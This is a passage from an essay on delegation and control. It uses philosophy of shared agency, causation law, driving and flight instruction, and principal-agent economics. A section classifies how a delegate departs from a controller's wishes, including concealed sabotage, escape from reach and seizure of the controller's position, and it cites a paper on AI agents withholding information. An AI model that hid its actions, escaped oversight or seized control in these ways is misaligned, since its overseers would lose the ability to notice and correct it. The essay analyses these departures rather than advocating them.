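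Bratman answered in 1997 that a person can intend more than they can settle alone if they can reasonably predict the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of a sunbather who intends to work on a tan at the beach this afternoon. The sunbather doesn't control the weather, but can still intend this if they can reasonably predict sun.

In his later paper, Bratman sets out what two people must believe for each to intend that they walk together. Each must believe that both have this intention, that each keeps it only while knowing that the other has it, and that if both have it they will walk together as a result. Each one's intention then "in a sense" controls the walk, partly by sustaining the other's. Velleman accepted in a footnote that Bratman had refuted the objection. He kept only the milder point that such intentions restate the problem of sharing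 discretion in a form that can be solved.

Roth agrees that people can still decide what to do in the usual way when someone has predicted it, but he doubts that prediction alone can explain how partners act together. In one example, someone wants a friend to join a political demonstration and knows the friend would never get round to it. This person arranges lunch and a film nearby, with free time in between, predicting that the friend will join the demonstration when they come across it. The prediction supports the plan, but Roth doubts that the two are attending the demonstration together, because one has used the other, even if kindly.

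He also finds the simple predictive view circular. To rely on a partner's intention that they walk together, a person has to judge that it will be effective. It will be effective only if the person also intends to walk. So the person has to predict their own intention in order to form it, and that prediction leaves them nothing to decide. Roth grants that Bratman's own, subtler view avoids this criticism.

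A passenger can avoid the circle more easily than a partner can. The passenger needs to predict only that *if* they say "left", the chauffeur will turn left, and they can make that prediction before deciding whether to say it. The boss in Velleman's example is in the same position, with a subordinate who will do whatever the boss says. In both cases, the controller can reasonably plan on the delegate's choice while the delegate remains able to choose otherwise.

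However well the passenger can predict the left turn, the chauffeur still decides whether to make it, because predictions and decisions rest on different kinds of reasons. The passenger expects the turn because the chauffeur has always followed instructions, while the chauffeur turns because the passenger asked and the road is clear. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) draws the same distinction for a person's view of their own future. A player can use the sort of evidence she would use about anyone else to conclude that she will lose a match, without deciding to lose.

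### When another person's act breaks the causal chain

Lawyers must decide how far back to trace responsibility when one person's act leads to harm through another person's choice. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave an influential answer in a 1959 book. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal law, quotes their rule that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. The rule requires that the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and is not acting in concert with the first. Lawyers call such an intervention a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act.

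The House of Lords relied on this principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*, in which a man died after injecting himself with a drug that another man had supplied. Since an informed adult of sound mind had decided to inject the drug, the supplier had not caused the injection. Similarly, if a chauffeur borrows the owner's car for an errand and robs a jeweller instead, the principle implies that lending the car did not cause the robbery. But a chauffeur who turns left when asked is acting in concert with the passenger, at least in the everyday sense, so the passenger's request still counts as a cause of the turn.

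The rule fits the idea that the result depends on the delegate once the delegate chooses. It also has some basis in how people think. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that Hart and Honoré claimed courts draw on distinctions from ordinary causal judgement. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for their two main principles, which concern abnormal events and people's choices. But evidence that people treat a free choice as a fresh start doesn't show that the choice had no earlier causes. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who built on Hart and Honoré's view, meant it as a principle for deciding who is responsible. He said that it was not a scientific theory and that human behaviour has causes one can study.

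Courts don't apply it consistently even for that. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that the man in *Kennedy (No 2)* was an addict craving his next dose, and many philosophers would consider such a person a model of someone acting unfreely. In *Blaue*, by contrast, the victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds after careful thought, yet her refusal didn't break the chain of causation, and the judges asked whether it was foreseeable.

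The same question arose in *Wallace*. A woman threw acid over a former lover, who was left in constant pain and later chose euthanasia in Belgium after doctors confirmed he was of sound mind. The trial judge ruled that there was no case for murder. The Court of Appeal disagreed and told the judge to ask the jury whether it had been reasonably foreseeable that he would commit suicide because of his injuries. The jury did not convict her of murder. If foreseeability can keep the chain of causation intact, a free and informed choice doesn't always break it. As in the debate between Velleman and Bratman, one person can foresee a choice that is still someone else's to make.

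A person can also remain responsible after the causal chain is broken. "Causation in the Law", an encyclopedia entry that shares its title with Hart and Honoré's book, notes that employers are sometimes liable for their employees' wrongs whether or not they caused them. Owners can likewise be liable for what their animals or machines do. Lawyers say such a person "bears the risk". An employer may therefore have to pay for an act they didn't want, didn't cause and couldn't stop, so legal responsibility is a poor guide to who had control.

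### Possible defiance and lost control

With its premises repaired, the argument shows that defiance is possible for any delegate who knows what the controller wants, has at least one option the controller would reject, and can take that option without outside restraint. Refusing to act is often such an option, so the argument applies to nearly all human delegates. It applies to a machine only if the machine has such an option and internally represents the controller's wishes.

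It doesn't follow that defiance is likely. That depends on the delegate's dispositions and the situation, and on how often the occasion arises. Suppose each trip carries an independent chance *p* that the chauffeur will defy an instruction. The chance of at least one defiance in *n* trips is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If *p* is one in a thousand, a passenger making a single trip can reasonably ignore the risk, but a firm that sends out a thousand cars has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one defiant chauffeur. If *p* is zero because the chauffeurs are all like the one with thirty years' service, the chance stays at zero however many trips they make. The argument is compatible with either value of *p*, and it also doesn't predict how often delegates will go wrong in other ways, such as by mistake.

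A controller may still have control after a delegate defies an order. They lose it only when they can no longer get the result they want in time, through the delegate or by other means. If at half past eight a chauffeur ignores an instruction to turn left, the passenger may still reach the station by nine, provided the chauffeur obeys at the next junction or the tram is running.

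## The learner driver and the student pilot: stepping in when the learner makes an unexpected move

A driving instructor may have only a second or two to correct a learner's mistake, much less time than a passenger may have when a chauffeur misses a turning. Eric Nettleship found this when he was teaching Lavinia Weston, a friend's wife, to drive. The blog post *The Legendary Lord Denning* (2007) reproduces the account by Lord Denning, one of the judges in the case. After stopping at a junction, Nettleship and Weston turned left at walking pace. He worked the gear lever and hand brake while she worked the clutch and steering wheel. He told her to straighten out, but she panicked, and by her own account her hands "seemed to freeze on the wheel". Nettleship at once took hold of the hand brake, reached for the wheel with his other hand, and nearly straightened the car. But its near side had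 already mounted the kerb, where it struck a lamp post, and the collision broke his left knee-cap.

Weston made an error and wasn't resisting anyone. The argument about delegation still applies to Nettleship, because he could correct her only after the car had begun to go wrong. He had kept the power to step in and used it without delay, but he was too late.

Nettleship sued Weston for his injury. The first judge dismissed the claim because he thought Nettleship had voluntarily accepted the risk, but in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) the English Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that a learner owes her instructor the same standard of care that a qualified driver owes to passengers and other road users. It also held that an instructor does not agree to bear a risk just by knowing about it. Nettleship had shown he did not agree by checking Weston's insurance before the lessons began. The court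 still halved his damages. According to E-Law Resources' *Nettleship v Weston*, it did so under a 1945 Act that allows judges to award less to someone who is partly to blame for their own injury.

Judges divide the blame for an accident by comparing faults, and a supervisor's faults can include things done long before the emergency. An equal split therefore doesn't show that each person had half the control. In *Imbree v McNeilly* (High Court of Australia, 2008), Paul Imbree had let an unlicensed sixteen-year-old drive a four-wheel-drive car on a gravel road, and sat beside him. The boy steered round a piece of tyre instead of driving over it. Imbree yelled at him to brake, but he didn't. When the car reached the far side of the road, the boy turned sharply left and accelerated, which rolled it over and left Imbree tetraplegic. The trial judge reduced Imbree's damages by 30 per cent for his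 own negligence. On the first appeal, one judge put his share of the blame at half and two put it at two-thirds. The High Court then restored the 30 per cent. Imbree's control over the car was the same under all of these assessments.

A controller can also take a risk and keep almost no power to limit it. In *Hinkson v Holder* (1990), a case in the Barbados Divisional Court, a driving instructor told a pupil that he wasn't ready for his test. The pupil insisted, so the instructor let him take it in the instructor's new van and warned him beforehand not to hit it. The warning couldn't correct the pupil's steering during the test, and he reversed into two poles. The instructor lost his claim for the repairs because he had known the pupil lacked skill, and the magistrate thought the warning didn't undo his acceptance of the risk.

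### Sally and her instructor

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza imagine an instructor whose power to step in is certain to work. They begin with an ordinary driver, Sally, who wants to turn right and steers the car right, though she could have steered it left. They say Sally has *guidance control* because she actually guides the car, and *regulative control* because she also has the power to guide it differently.

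They then put Sally in a driving-school car with dual controls. The instructor is happy for her to turn right and does nothing. If she had shown any sign of going another way, the instructor would have used the second set of controls to turn the car right. Sally still has guidance control because she steers the car, but she has lost regulative control because the car will go right whatever she tries.

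Fischer and Ravizza use the case to argue that people can be morally responsible for what they do even when they couldn't have changed the outcome. Sally turned right for her own reasons, and the instructor's unused controls played no part. Guidance control requires that the process leading to the action be the person's own and that it respond to reasons. If Sally had seen a child in the road on the right, she would have tried to steer away, even though the instructor would have stopped her from succeeding.

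By this test, Weston lost guidance control when she panicked. Her hands determined where the car went, but her grip on the wheel no longer responded to reasons, including the instruction she had just heard. Nettleship wasn't steering, and he couldn't straighten the car in time, so for a second or two nobody controlled its direction.

Sally's instructor lacks guidance control because Sally is the one steering the car. But the instructor can make sure that it goes right and could presumably have taken it left, so the instructor has the power that Sally lacks. One driver normally has both of Fischer and Ravizza's kinds of control, but here Sally has one and the instructor has the other.

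An instructor's power depends on the equipment. The instructor in the example can steer, and so can complete the turn if Sally won't. The instructors Schmidl observed in German driving-school cars for *The Driving Lesson as a Socio-Technical Situation* (2021) had a second set of pedals. Pedals let an instructor stop the car but not steer it round a corner, so in Rescher's terms they give the instructor negative but not positive control over the turn.

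### Control held in reserve

Whether Sally's instructor was in control while doing nothing depends on whether being ready to act can count as control. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks it can. A rider may let a horse choose its own way across a field and pull on the reins only if it strays. On Pettit's view, the rider controls the horse's course throughout. This is *standby control*, the power to step in, held by a controller who is not currently acting.

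One objection is that an unused power does nothing. The horse crossed the field because there was grass on the other side, and it would have taken the same path with a sleeping rider. Sally would have turned right even if the instructor's seat had been empty. If an unused power were enough for control, every front-seat passenger would be controlling the car, since any of them can grab the steering wheel, but most of them aren't.

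The objection is correct that Sally's steering, not the instructor, explains why the car went right. The instructor explains why the car would still have gone right if Sally had changed her mind. Pettit drew this distinction in a 1995 article about self-interest. He argued that people may act from habit or principle most of the time, and from self-interest only when their habits harm their interests too much. Self-interest then explains why the pattern of behaviour is resilient, even though it did not produce the behaviour. Similarly, a thermostat that leaves the heater off for hours on a mild day is still controlling the temperature, because it would switch the heater on if the room got cold.

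This also shows why most front-seat passengers are not in control. Unlike a thermostat, a passenger reading a newspaper isn't monitoring anything, and one who doesn't mind where the car goes has no standard for deciding when it has strayed. Standby control requires attention, a standard, and the willingness and physical ability to act.

The objection does point to a practical weakness in standby control, which depends on what would happen if the delegate went wrong. Nobody can be sure of that until it happens. While Weston was driving well, Nettleship seemed to be in the same position as Sally's instructor. He sat beside the driver, watching the road, with the hand brake within reach. Fischer and Ravizza stipulate that their instructor would succeed, but a real instructor might not act in time.

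### Takeover time

A controller on standby has to notice that something is wrong, decide to step in, and make a correction that takes effect. Together these make up the *takeover time*. Standby control works only if it is shorter than the time before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{effect}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

All times are measured from the moment the delegate begins to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a learner is driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and begins to drift towards the kerb. The instructor takes 0.7 seconds to notice, 0.5 seconds to decide that the learner isn't going to correct it, and 0.6 seconds to reach the wheel and straighten the car. The takeover time is 1.8 seconds, during which the car travels 25 metres.

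On a wide, empty road those 25 metres may not matter. But a car that starts 1.5 metres from the kerb and drifts sideways at 1 metre per second reaches the kerb in 1.5 seconds, and the instructor is 0.3 seconds too late despite having made no mistake. If the car drifts at the same speed from 3 metres out, the instructor has more than a second to spare.

Driving slowly gives less protection than one might expect. A car moving at 5 km/h and pointing at 45 degrees to the kerb approaches it at about 1 metre per second, as fast as the car in the example. This helps explain how Nettleship could run out of time even though Weston's car was moving at walking pace, since it was still turning left after it should have straightened. A low speed does make the impact gentler and lets the brakes stop the car in a much shorter distance.

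Weston's error was also hard to notice early because it was a failure to act. An instructor can see the wheel move when a learner swerves, but a learner who fails to straighten out looks at first like one who is about to do it. Learners are often slow, so an instructor who knows that a pupil usually takes a second to respond will see nothing unusual until that second has passed. In the example above, that leaves only half a second before the car hits the kerb.

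Instructors can gain some time by watching the learner as well as the road. Schmidl, who observed and filmed lessons at two driving schools between 2016 and 2019, describes how instructors use learners' eye and body movements to infer how the learners understand the situation. A learner who hasn't looked at a parked van probably isn't planning to steer round it, so the instructor can mention the van before the learner needs to steer.

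This works only if the instructor is paying attention. Mondaq's *Sweeney v Thornton* (2010) describes an Australian case in which a learner won damages from his supervising driver. The supervisor said he had had little time to act, but the judge was inclined to blame the supervisor's tiredness and lack of focus. The commentary concluded that supervisors have a duty to give constant, updated instruction. Mondaq's *Court relaxes the extent of a supervising driver's duty of care* reports a more lenient appeal ruling, under which a supervisor must give directions, but not at every change in driving conditions.

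A correction can itself cause an accident, which is a good reason not to require constant instruction. In a motorcycle case before the High Court of Australia, the plaintiff told the rider he was going too fast. The rider tried to change to a lower gear and failed, which caused the accident. The trial judge suggested to the jury that the two might have been managing the motorcycle together.

An instructor can also save time by deciding in advance to take the wheel at the first sign of a drift. In the example, this might cut the decision time from 0.5 seconds to 0.1. The takeover time then falls to 1.4 seconds, and the car narrowly misses the kerb. But the instructor will also take the wheel from learners who were about to correct the drift themselves.

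When an instructor and a learner are both holding the wheel, the hardest part of a correction can be making it take effect. Weston held on, in Nettleship's words, "in a vice-like grip". She wasn't trying to stop him, but he had to pull against her as well as turn the car. A separate brake pedal for the instructor avoids this problem, because a learner who has frozen at the wheel can't hold that pedal up.

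### Height and time

Pilots can give themselves more time to recover from a mistake by flying higher. Suppose a student lets the aircraft get so slow that it stalls, which means the wings lose much of their lift and the aircraft drops, and the instructor needs 60 metres of height to take over and recover. At 1,000 metres the stall is a useful lesson, and the instructor may even have asked for it, but at 30 metres, on the approach to a runway, the aircraft will hit the ground before even a skilful instructor can recover.

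A fast aircraft can run out of height quickly. In *I Have the Jet*, Marselus, a retired United States Air Force pilot who now teaches aviation, describes a lesson in an F-15E fighter over the Atlantic. The student was supposed to bank and turn through 180 degrees, but he rolled too far and pulled the aircraft into a vertical dive. Marselus alerted him to the dive angle, but the student rolled to another heading with the aircraft still pointing straight down. Marselus told him to pull out and got no reaction, so he said "I have the jet" and pulled out himself, a few seconds before they would have hit the water.

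Unlike Weston, the F-15E student hadn't frozen. He later explained that he had been trying to work out which heading to pull towards, though the heading no longer mattered. An instructor can easily mistake this kind of activity for a recovery, but the student, like Weston, didn't make the one movement that would have helped.

In a dive, it is easier to count metres than seconds. For illustration, take an aircraft descending vertically at 300 metres per second and an instructor with the same takeover time of 1.8 seconds. The aircraft falls 540 metres before it begins to respond. It then has to follow a curve to become level. If it turns at six times the acceleration of gravity, and its speed stays the same, the radius of the curve is

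$$r = \frac{v^2}{a} = \frac{300^2}{6 \times 9.8} \approx 1{,}530 \text{ metres}$$

The aircraft loses that much height in the pull-out, for a total of about 2,070 metres. At 2,000 metres, this instructor would already be too late, even though the aircraft would still be more than six seconds from the water. A controller can therefore lose control well before any harm occurs.

Marselus recommends three steps if there is time. The instructor first describes what needs attention, for example by saying "airspeed" to a student who is getting slow. If that doesn't work, the instructor gives a direction, such as "advance power". If that doesn't work either, the instructor takes the controls. Marselus says the two spoken steps deal with well over 90 per cent of situations, though this is an experienced instructor's estimate, not a measured result.

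If each spoken step takes three seconds, including the wait for a response, an instructor who tries both before taking over needs nearly eight seconds. There is usually enough time for that at height, but there may not be during a landing. For landings, Marselus recommends the "gun-ready" position, with one hand close to the yoke (the aircraft's control wheel) and the other ready to take the throttle. This shortens the last part of the takeover time because the instructor's hands have almost no distance to travel.

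### Who has the controls

Dual controls create a problem that a chauffeur and passenger don't have, because each pilot may be wrong about which of them is flying. Aviation Safety, an American magazine for pilots, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, has linked accidents to misunderstandings of this kind. They can go wrong in two ways:

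| | Instructor believes the student is flying | Instructor believes the instructor is flying |
|---|---|---|
| Student believes the student is flying | The student flies | Both fly, and may work against each other |
| Student believes the instructor is flying | Nobody means to be flying | The instructor flies |

The FAA recommends a spoken exchange to prevent both failures. To hand over control, the instructor says "You have the flight controls", and the student replies "I have the flight controls". *The balancing act… When should an instructor take the controls?* (Morey, 2023) gives the exchange for taking control back. The instructor says "I have the flight controls", the student answers "You have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats the first phrase to confirm.

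The reply matters because without it, the first speaker can't tell whether the other has heard. If an instructor says "You have the flight controls" and lets go, but the student didn't hear, nobody is flying. The final confirmation tells the student that the instructor heard the reply. But the exchange takes several seconds, and Morey accepts shorter phrases such as "My airplane" when time is short. In an emergency, he says, an instructor may take the controls first and explain afterwards. This is faster, but it brings back some risk that both will be flying at once.

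An instructor can even fly an aircraft without realising it. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme for aviation safety, published an account by a pilot who had been a teenage glider cadet in the 1990s. He suspected that his instructor, in the seat behind, was interfering with the controls, so after launching and levelling off, he took his hands and feet off them. The glider turned left through 90 degrees, on to the next leg of the usual circuit, and a little later turned right through 270 degrees, as a pilot who is slightly too high might do. Then the nose began to drop and the speed increased, and the instructor shouted at the cadet for going too fast. The cadet replied that he hadn't touched the controls since releasing the launch cable.

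The instructor had been flying the glider from habit while believing that the cadet had control. His movements were skilled and suited to the circuit, but because he thought he was only supervising, he didn't take responsibility for the speed when it began to rise. The cadet knew that the instructor was flying and deliberately did nothing. Each was relying on the other, so they were in the bottom-left cell of the table, except that the instructor had actually been flying for much of the time.

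The same contributor had a similar problem in 2020 while training to fly at night. The instructor pushed and held the controls through each landing, then stopped controlling the aircraft without warning about ten seconds after one touchdown. The aircraft began to wander on the runway, and the student had to grab the controls again. The contributor says confusion is also common when an instructor makes one brief correction during a landing without saying anything. The student doesn't know whether to let go or keep flying, and the two may lose vital seconds finding out.

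CHIRP compares these experiences with an accident at Kemble in England in August 2022. A student and instructor in a light aircraft were attempting a go-around (abandoning a landing and climbing away). After a confused handover, they didn't complete the necessary actions effectively. The aircraft veered left, was too slow to climb, and came down between two parked airliners. It lost the outer part of its right wing, then went through the airfield fence, across a road and into a ditch. The accident shows how little time there is to sort out a confused handover near the ground, though a single case can't show how often such confusion has these results.

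Having the controls is also different from being in command. Morey points out that, in conventional training, the instructor is pilot-in-command even while the student is flying, and faces the penalties for any breach of regulations. The spoken exchange transfers only the work of flying. The instructor keeps authority over the flight, and therefore the right to take the controls back.

### Waiting long enough for the learner to learn

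These considerations seem to favour stepping in early, since an instructor who takes over at the first sign of trouble will rarely be too late. But most controllers who delegate a task want it done and don't much mind who does it, whereas an instructor wants the learner to become able to do it. Taking over may keep the flight safe but stop the student from learning. Morey complains that flight instructors often correct a mistake before the student has had time to recognise it, which interrupts the student's thinking.

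Too much help can also hide what the student can't do. The glider pilot who wrote to CHIRP points out that a student whose instructor is heavy-handed on the controls may never learn how the aircraft feels without that help. During the night training, the contributor flew eight circuits and didn't make any of the landings. Neither the student nor the instructor can tell from such a flight whether the student would have managed alone. They may find out only when the student first flies solo.

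Suppose the student has made an error and the instructor has reached the last moment at which stepping in would still work. Let *p* be the chance that the student will correct the error unaided, *H* the harm if the student doesn't, and *L* the value of the lesson that stepping in would destroy. The instructor should wait only if

$$(1 - p)H < L$$

If the harm is five times as bad as losing the lesson, waiting is worthwhile whenever the student is more than 80 per cent likely to succeed. If it is a thousand times as bad, the instructor needs to be more than 99.9 per cent sure. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely in a cockpit, but Morey similarly advises instructors to take over earlier when the "disaster factor" is high, and says they can tolerate a poorly flown exercise more readily than a poor landing.

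Schmidl recorded a driving lesson in which a learner's mistake did very little harm. She was reversing into a parking space, and the car's distance sensor beeped faster as she approached the kerb. When the beeping became a continuous tone, she kept reversing for a few more centimetres. The instructor had a brake pedal but didn't use it. He told her that the sensor was quite sensitive and that the back of the car had touched the kerb, and she learned what the continuous tone meant.

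Morey warns, however, that beginners may learn a bad practice if the instructor lets them repeat it. For them, he recommends stepping in earlier to demonstrate the right technique, while an experienced pilot on a refresher course may gain more from working out a solution alone. In the inequality, *L* can be small or even negative for a beginner, and *p* is usually lower too.

According to Morey, experienced instructors generally know better how far they can let a student go, but even they need about a hundred hours in an unfamiliar type of aircraft to become comfortable with it. An instructor who is slow to recognise trouble, or unsure how the aircraft will respond, needs more time to take over and so has to step in sooner. Students of a less skilled instructor may therefore get less practice at recovering from mistakes, even if the instructor is equally keen to let them learn.

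An instructor can sometimes intervene and still leave the correction to the learner. In another of Schmidl's recordings, a learner reversed quickly with the steering wheel turned hard to the right. The distance sensor stayed silent because there was nothing close behind. The instructor imitated the sensor instead of braking or saying "stop", making a series of "sh" sounds that got faster as the car did. The learner slowed down, stopped and asked whether it had been too much. The instructor could still have braked if the learner hadn't responded.

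Instructors can also choose a setting with more room for error, which gives them more time to step in before a mistake causes harm. Schmidl notes that learner drivers benefit from practising parking in quiet side streets. A student pilot can practise stalls at 1,000 metres, and Morey says that a 10,000-foot runway leaves more options than a short gravel strip in the back country. But students have to learn landing near the ground, where the instructor has to keep both hands close to the controls without touching them and decide during each approach how much longer to let the student fly.

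## How a delegate departs from what the controller wanted

When a learner fails to straighten the wheel, the instructor may not know whether the learner froze, misheard or chose to ignore the instruction. The car goes the wrong way in each case, but repeating the instruction will help only a learner who misheard it. When delegated work lasts hours or days, the controller has more time to find out why the delegate departed from what they wanted, and more possible explanations to consider.

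### Eight reasons why a parcel doesn't arrive

Suppose a dispatcher asks a courier to take a parcel to a clinic by five o'clock. At five the clinic phones to say that it has received nothing. Any of these things may have happened:

1. *Mistake.* The courier meant to go to 61 Mill Lane, as the label said, but left the parcel at number 16.
2. *Misreading of the order.* The dispatcher said "Get a signature", meaning that anyone at the clinic could sign. The courier thought it had to be the doctor named on the label, who was out, and brought the parcel back.
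3. *Honest use of discretion.* A fire alarm had emptied the clinic, which the order didn't cover. The courier took the parcel back to the depot for safety, but the dispatcher would have preferred the pharmacy next door.
4. *Slackness.* The courier took a long lunch, ran out of time and blamed the traffic.
5. *Open refusal.* The courier told the dispatcher at noon that the clinic was outside the agreed area and that someone else would have to go.
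6. *Concealed sabotage.* The courier had a grudge against the firm, threw the parcel into a canal and recorded it as delivered.
7. *Escape from reach.* The courier switched off the phone and the van's tracker and drove away with the parcel.
8. *Seizure of the controller's position.* The courier got hold of the dispatcher's password, locked the dispatcher out of the system and began giving orders to the other couriers.

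These departures differ in whether the delegate knows that the controller wants something else, hides the act, or tries to stop the controller from putting things right.

| Departure | Knows? | Hides the act? | Opposes correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | No | No | No |
| Misreading of the order | No | No | No |
| Honest use of discretion | No | No | No |
| Slackness | Yes | Often | No |
| Open refusal | Yes | No | Not if the courier hands back the parcel |
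| Concealed sabotage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Escape from reach | Yes | Hides the van, but not the fact of leaving | Yes |
| Seizure of the controller's position | Yes | Perhaps at first | Yes |

The questions don't distinguish between a mistake, a misreading and an honest use of discretion. These differ in what the courier got wrong: the house number, the meaning of the order, or what the dispatcher would want in a case the order didn't cover. A dispatcher might prevent these errors with a clearer label, a more exact instruction, or an explanation of why the clinic needs the parcel, but not by looking for signs of disloyalty.

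A courier who refuses an order doesn't necessarily oppose correction, because the dispatcher can still send someone else. Locking the parcel in the van as well is more serious, because it stops a replacement from delivering it.

Slackness and sabotage can both involve lying. The slack courier lies to avoid blame, and will probably still make the delivery if the dispatcher phones and insists, whereas the saboteur lies so that nobody will replace the parcel in time. In both cases the lie lengthens the takeover time, because the dispatcher takes longer to notice that anything is wrong.

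After sabotage, the dispatcher still has every power to correct the problem but sees no reason to use it. After an escape, the dispatcher knows about the problem but can't reach the courier. After a seizure, the courier holds the powers the dispatcher would need to correct the problem.

A departure can change from one kind to another. If the courier realises the mistake outside number 16 and drives off anyway, the mistake becomes resistance. Knowledge also comes in degrees. A courier who leaves a message unread because he suspects it says to turn back doesn't quite know what the dispatcher wants, but avoiding the message for that reason seems to count as resistance.

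### Differing aims, hidden action and hidden information

Of the eight departures, economists have paid particular attention to slackness. They call the controller the *principal* and the delegate the *agent*, and they study what happens when the two want different things. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), the agent may then put its own motives first, withhold information and compromise what the principal intended.

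Differing aims matter much more because the dispatcher can't see everything, and so can't pay only for good work. Two kinds of things can be hidden from the dispatcher. *Hidden action* is conduct the principal can't observe, such as how hard the courier tries. *Hidden information* is something the agent knows and the principal doesn't, such as how long a delivery round takes.

A simple calculation shows why hidden action is expensive. Suppose careful work costs the courier the equivalent of £10 a trip in effort, and raises the chance of a punctual delivery from 60 to 90 per cent. If the dispatcher could see the effort, an extra £10 would buy it. If the dispatcher can see only whether the parcel arrives on time, the firm has to offer a bonus *b* for punctuality, and the courier will make the effort only if

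$$(0.9 - 0.6)\,b \geq 10, \quad \text{so} \quad b \geq 33.33$$

The courier earns the bonus on 90 per cent of trips, so it costs the firm an average of £30 a trip, three times the cost of the effort. This assumes that the firm can't cut the basic wage to make up for the bonus. Since the effort adds 30 percentage points to the chance of punctuality, the bonus pays for itself only if a punctual delivery is worth more than £100 to the firm. If it is worth £60, the firm would pay £10 for effort it could see, but it does better to offer no bonus and accept that the courier won't make the effort.

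The courier can also take advantage of knowing things the firm doesn't. A courier who says that a three-hour round takes five hours gains two hours of free time. Tracking the van may not expose the lie, because the courier can drive slowly. The problem can begin before hiring, since applicants usually know better than the firm how careful they are.

Paying a delegate for results can also create new departures from what the controller wanted. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) briefly surveys the economic literature and points out that qualities such as prudence, fairness and safety margins are hard to measure and write into a contract. A bonus for punctuality may therefore lead a courier to drive dangerously to arrive on time. According to Park, organisations respond with rules about what people must not do and who must review exceptions.

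The principal-agent account explains slackness well and also covers the courier who passes off a self-serving choice as an honest use of discretion. It explains much less about the courier who misread "Get a signature", because that courier wanted exactly what the dispatcher wanted.

### Approving what someone else has decided

A delegate who has information the controller lacks can gain the power to decide, even when the controller approves every decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. An officer whose platoon ignores orders has formal authority without real authority. Aghion and Tirole show how a controller can be in the same position even when nobody disobeys.

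The model fits a dispatcher who wants to add one new delivery round and asks a courier to help choose it. At first all the rounds look alike. One would be best for the firm, and one would be best for the courier, perhaps because it ends near the courier's home. These may be the same round. Some rounds would be so bad that choosing blindly is worse than adding none.

The dispatcher and the courier both look into the options, and each learns either everything about them or nothing. The dispatcher is informed with probability *E* and the courier with probability *e*. An informed dispatcher chooses the round that is best for the firm. If only the courier is informed, the courier proposes the round the courier likes best, and the dispatcher approves it because on average it is better for the firm than no new round. If neither is informed, they add no round.

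Suppose, for illustration, that *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.8:

| Who decides | Probability |
|---|---|
| The dispatcher | 0.3 = 30% |
| The courier | (1 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 56% |
| Nobody, so nothing happens | (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.8) = 14% |

The dispatcher could overrule the courier every time, but the courier effectively decides almost twice as often as the dispatcher does. How much this harms the firm depends on how often the two prefer the same option, a probability that Aghion and Tirole call α in the simplest version of their model. If α is 0.6, the dispatcher approves a round that isn't the firm's best in 0.56 × 0.4, or about 22 per cent, of cases. As with slackness, the courier knows this but wouldn't resist being overruled.

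The dispatcher might try to regain control by investigating more thoroughly. When both sides know in advance what counts as cheating, closer checking makes an agent behave better. But in the work Aghion and Tirole study, the agent has to find out what the options are, and closer checking discourages initiative. The courier's research affects the choice only when the dispatcher is uninformed, so the courier's expected reward for it is proportional to 1 − *E*, the probability that the dispatcher is uninformed.

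Suppose the courier's chance of becoming informed is proportional to that reward. If the dispatcher raises *E* from 0.3 to 0.6, *e* falls from 0.8 to about 0.46. The dispatcher now decides 60 per cent of the time and the courier about 18 per cent, but nothing happens in about 22 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. The firm still gets its best round more often, though the dispatcher spends more time on research and gets less help from the courier.

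A controller can encourage initiative by giving the delegate the formal right to decide. Aghion and Tirole call this delegation, but in their model the principal can't overrule the agent's choice afterwards, so it is closer to ceding control, as defined earlier. They also describe *contingent delegation*, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can stop the action later, at a cost. If calling back a van costs £50, a sensible dispatcher will let a £20 error stand and correct a £200 one. A controller who knowingly leaves a departure alone may therefore still be able to correct it.

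Real authority also tends to move to the delegate when the controller is overloaded or short of time. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Real authority can also move the other way. In Hidir and Migrow's model, a principal who is good enough at gathering information gives the agent the right to decide but keeps real authority by making recommendations, which the agent approves whenever the agent's own research has failed.

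### Doing the job badly and leaving it

Courts need a different classification when a delegate injures someone, because they must decide whether the employer should pay. English judges still use a distinction from an 1834 case, described in Case Judgments' *Joel v Morison (1834)*. Morison's servant was driving a horse and cart on his master's business and made a detour to visit a friend. On the way he knocked down Joel, who was crossing the street.

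The judge, Baron Parke, said that a master is liable for a servant who makes a detour while on the master's business, even against the master's implied commands, but not for one who is "going on a frolic of his own" and isn't on the master's business at all. Morison was liable because his servant was still doing his job despite the detour.

The rule separates doing a job badly from leaving it. The firm will probably have to pay if the courier with the clinic's parcel hits a cyclist while speeding, lost or taking a slightly longer route past a friend's house. It probably won't have to pay if the courier has abandoned the round and is driving the van to the seaside. In Counsel Stack's *Loomis v. Hollister* (1903), a Connecticut case, the jury had to decide whether an ice-delivery driver was doing his master's business in a negligent and disobedient way or had abandoned it for his own.

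In the Illinois case *John S. Oxford, Appellant, v. David Peter, Appellee*, a man told a boy to drive cattle out of a field. The boy drove them somewhere else, and one of the animals died. The court held that a master who gives general directions and trusts the servant's discretion may be liable for what the servant does, but not if the servant goes beyond specific directions. This rule makes liability depend on how much discretion the controller granted, which fits poorly with *Joel v Morison*, in which disobeying the master did not by itself take the servant off the master's business.

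Two recent cases against the supermarket chain Morrisons show that the distinction has little to do with obedience. In one, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2016, a petrol-station employee named Mr Khan attacked a customer and ignored a supervisor who told him to stop. The court held that Khan was purporting to act on his employer's business when he ordered the customer to stay away from the premises, so Morrisons was liable whatever his personal motive.

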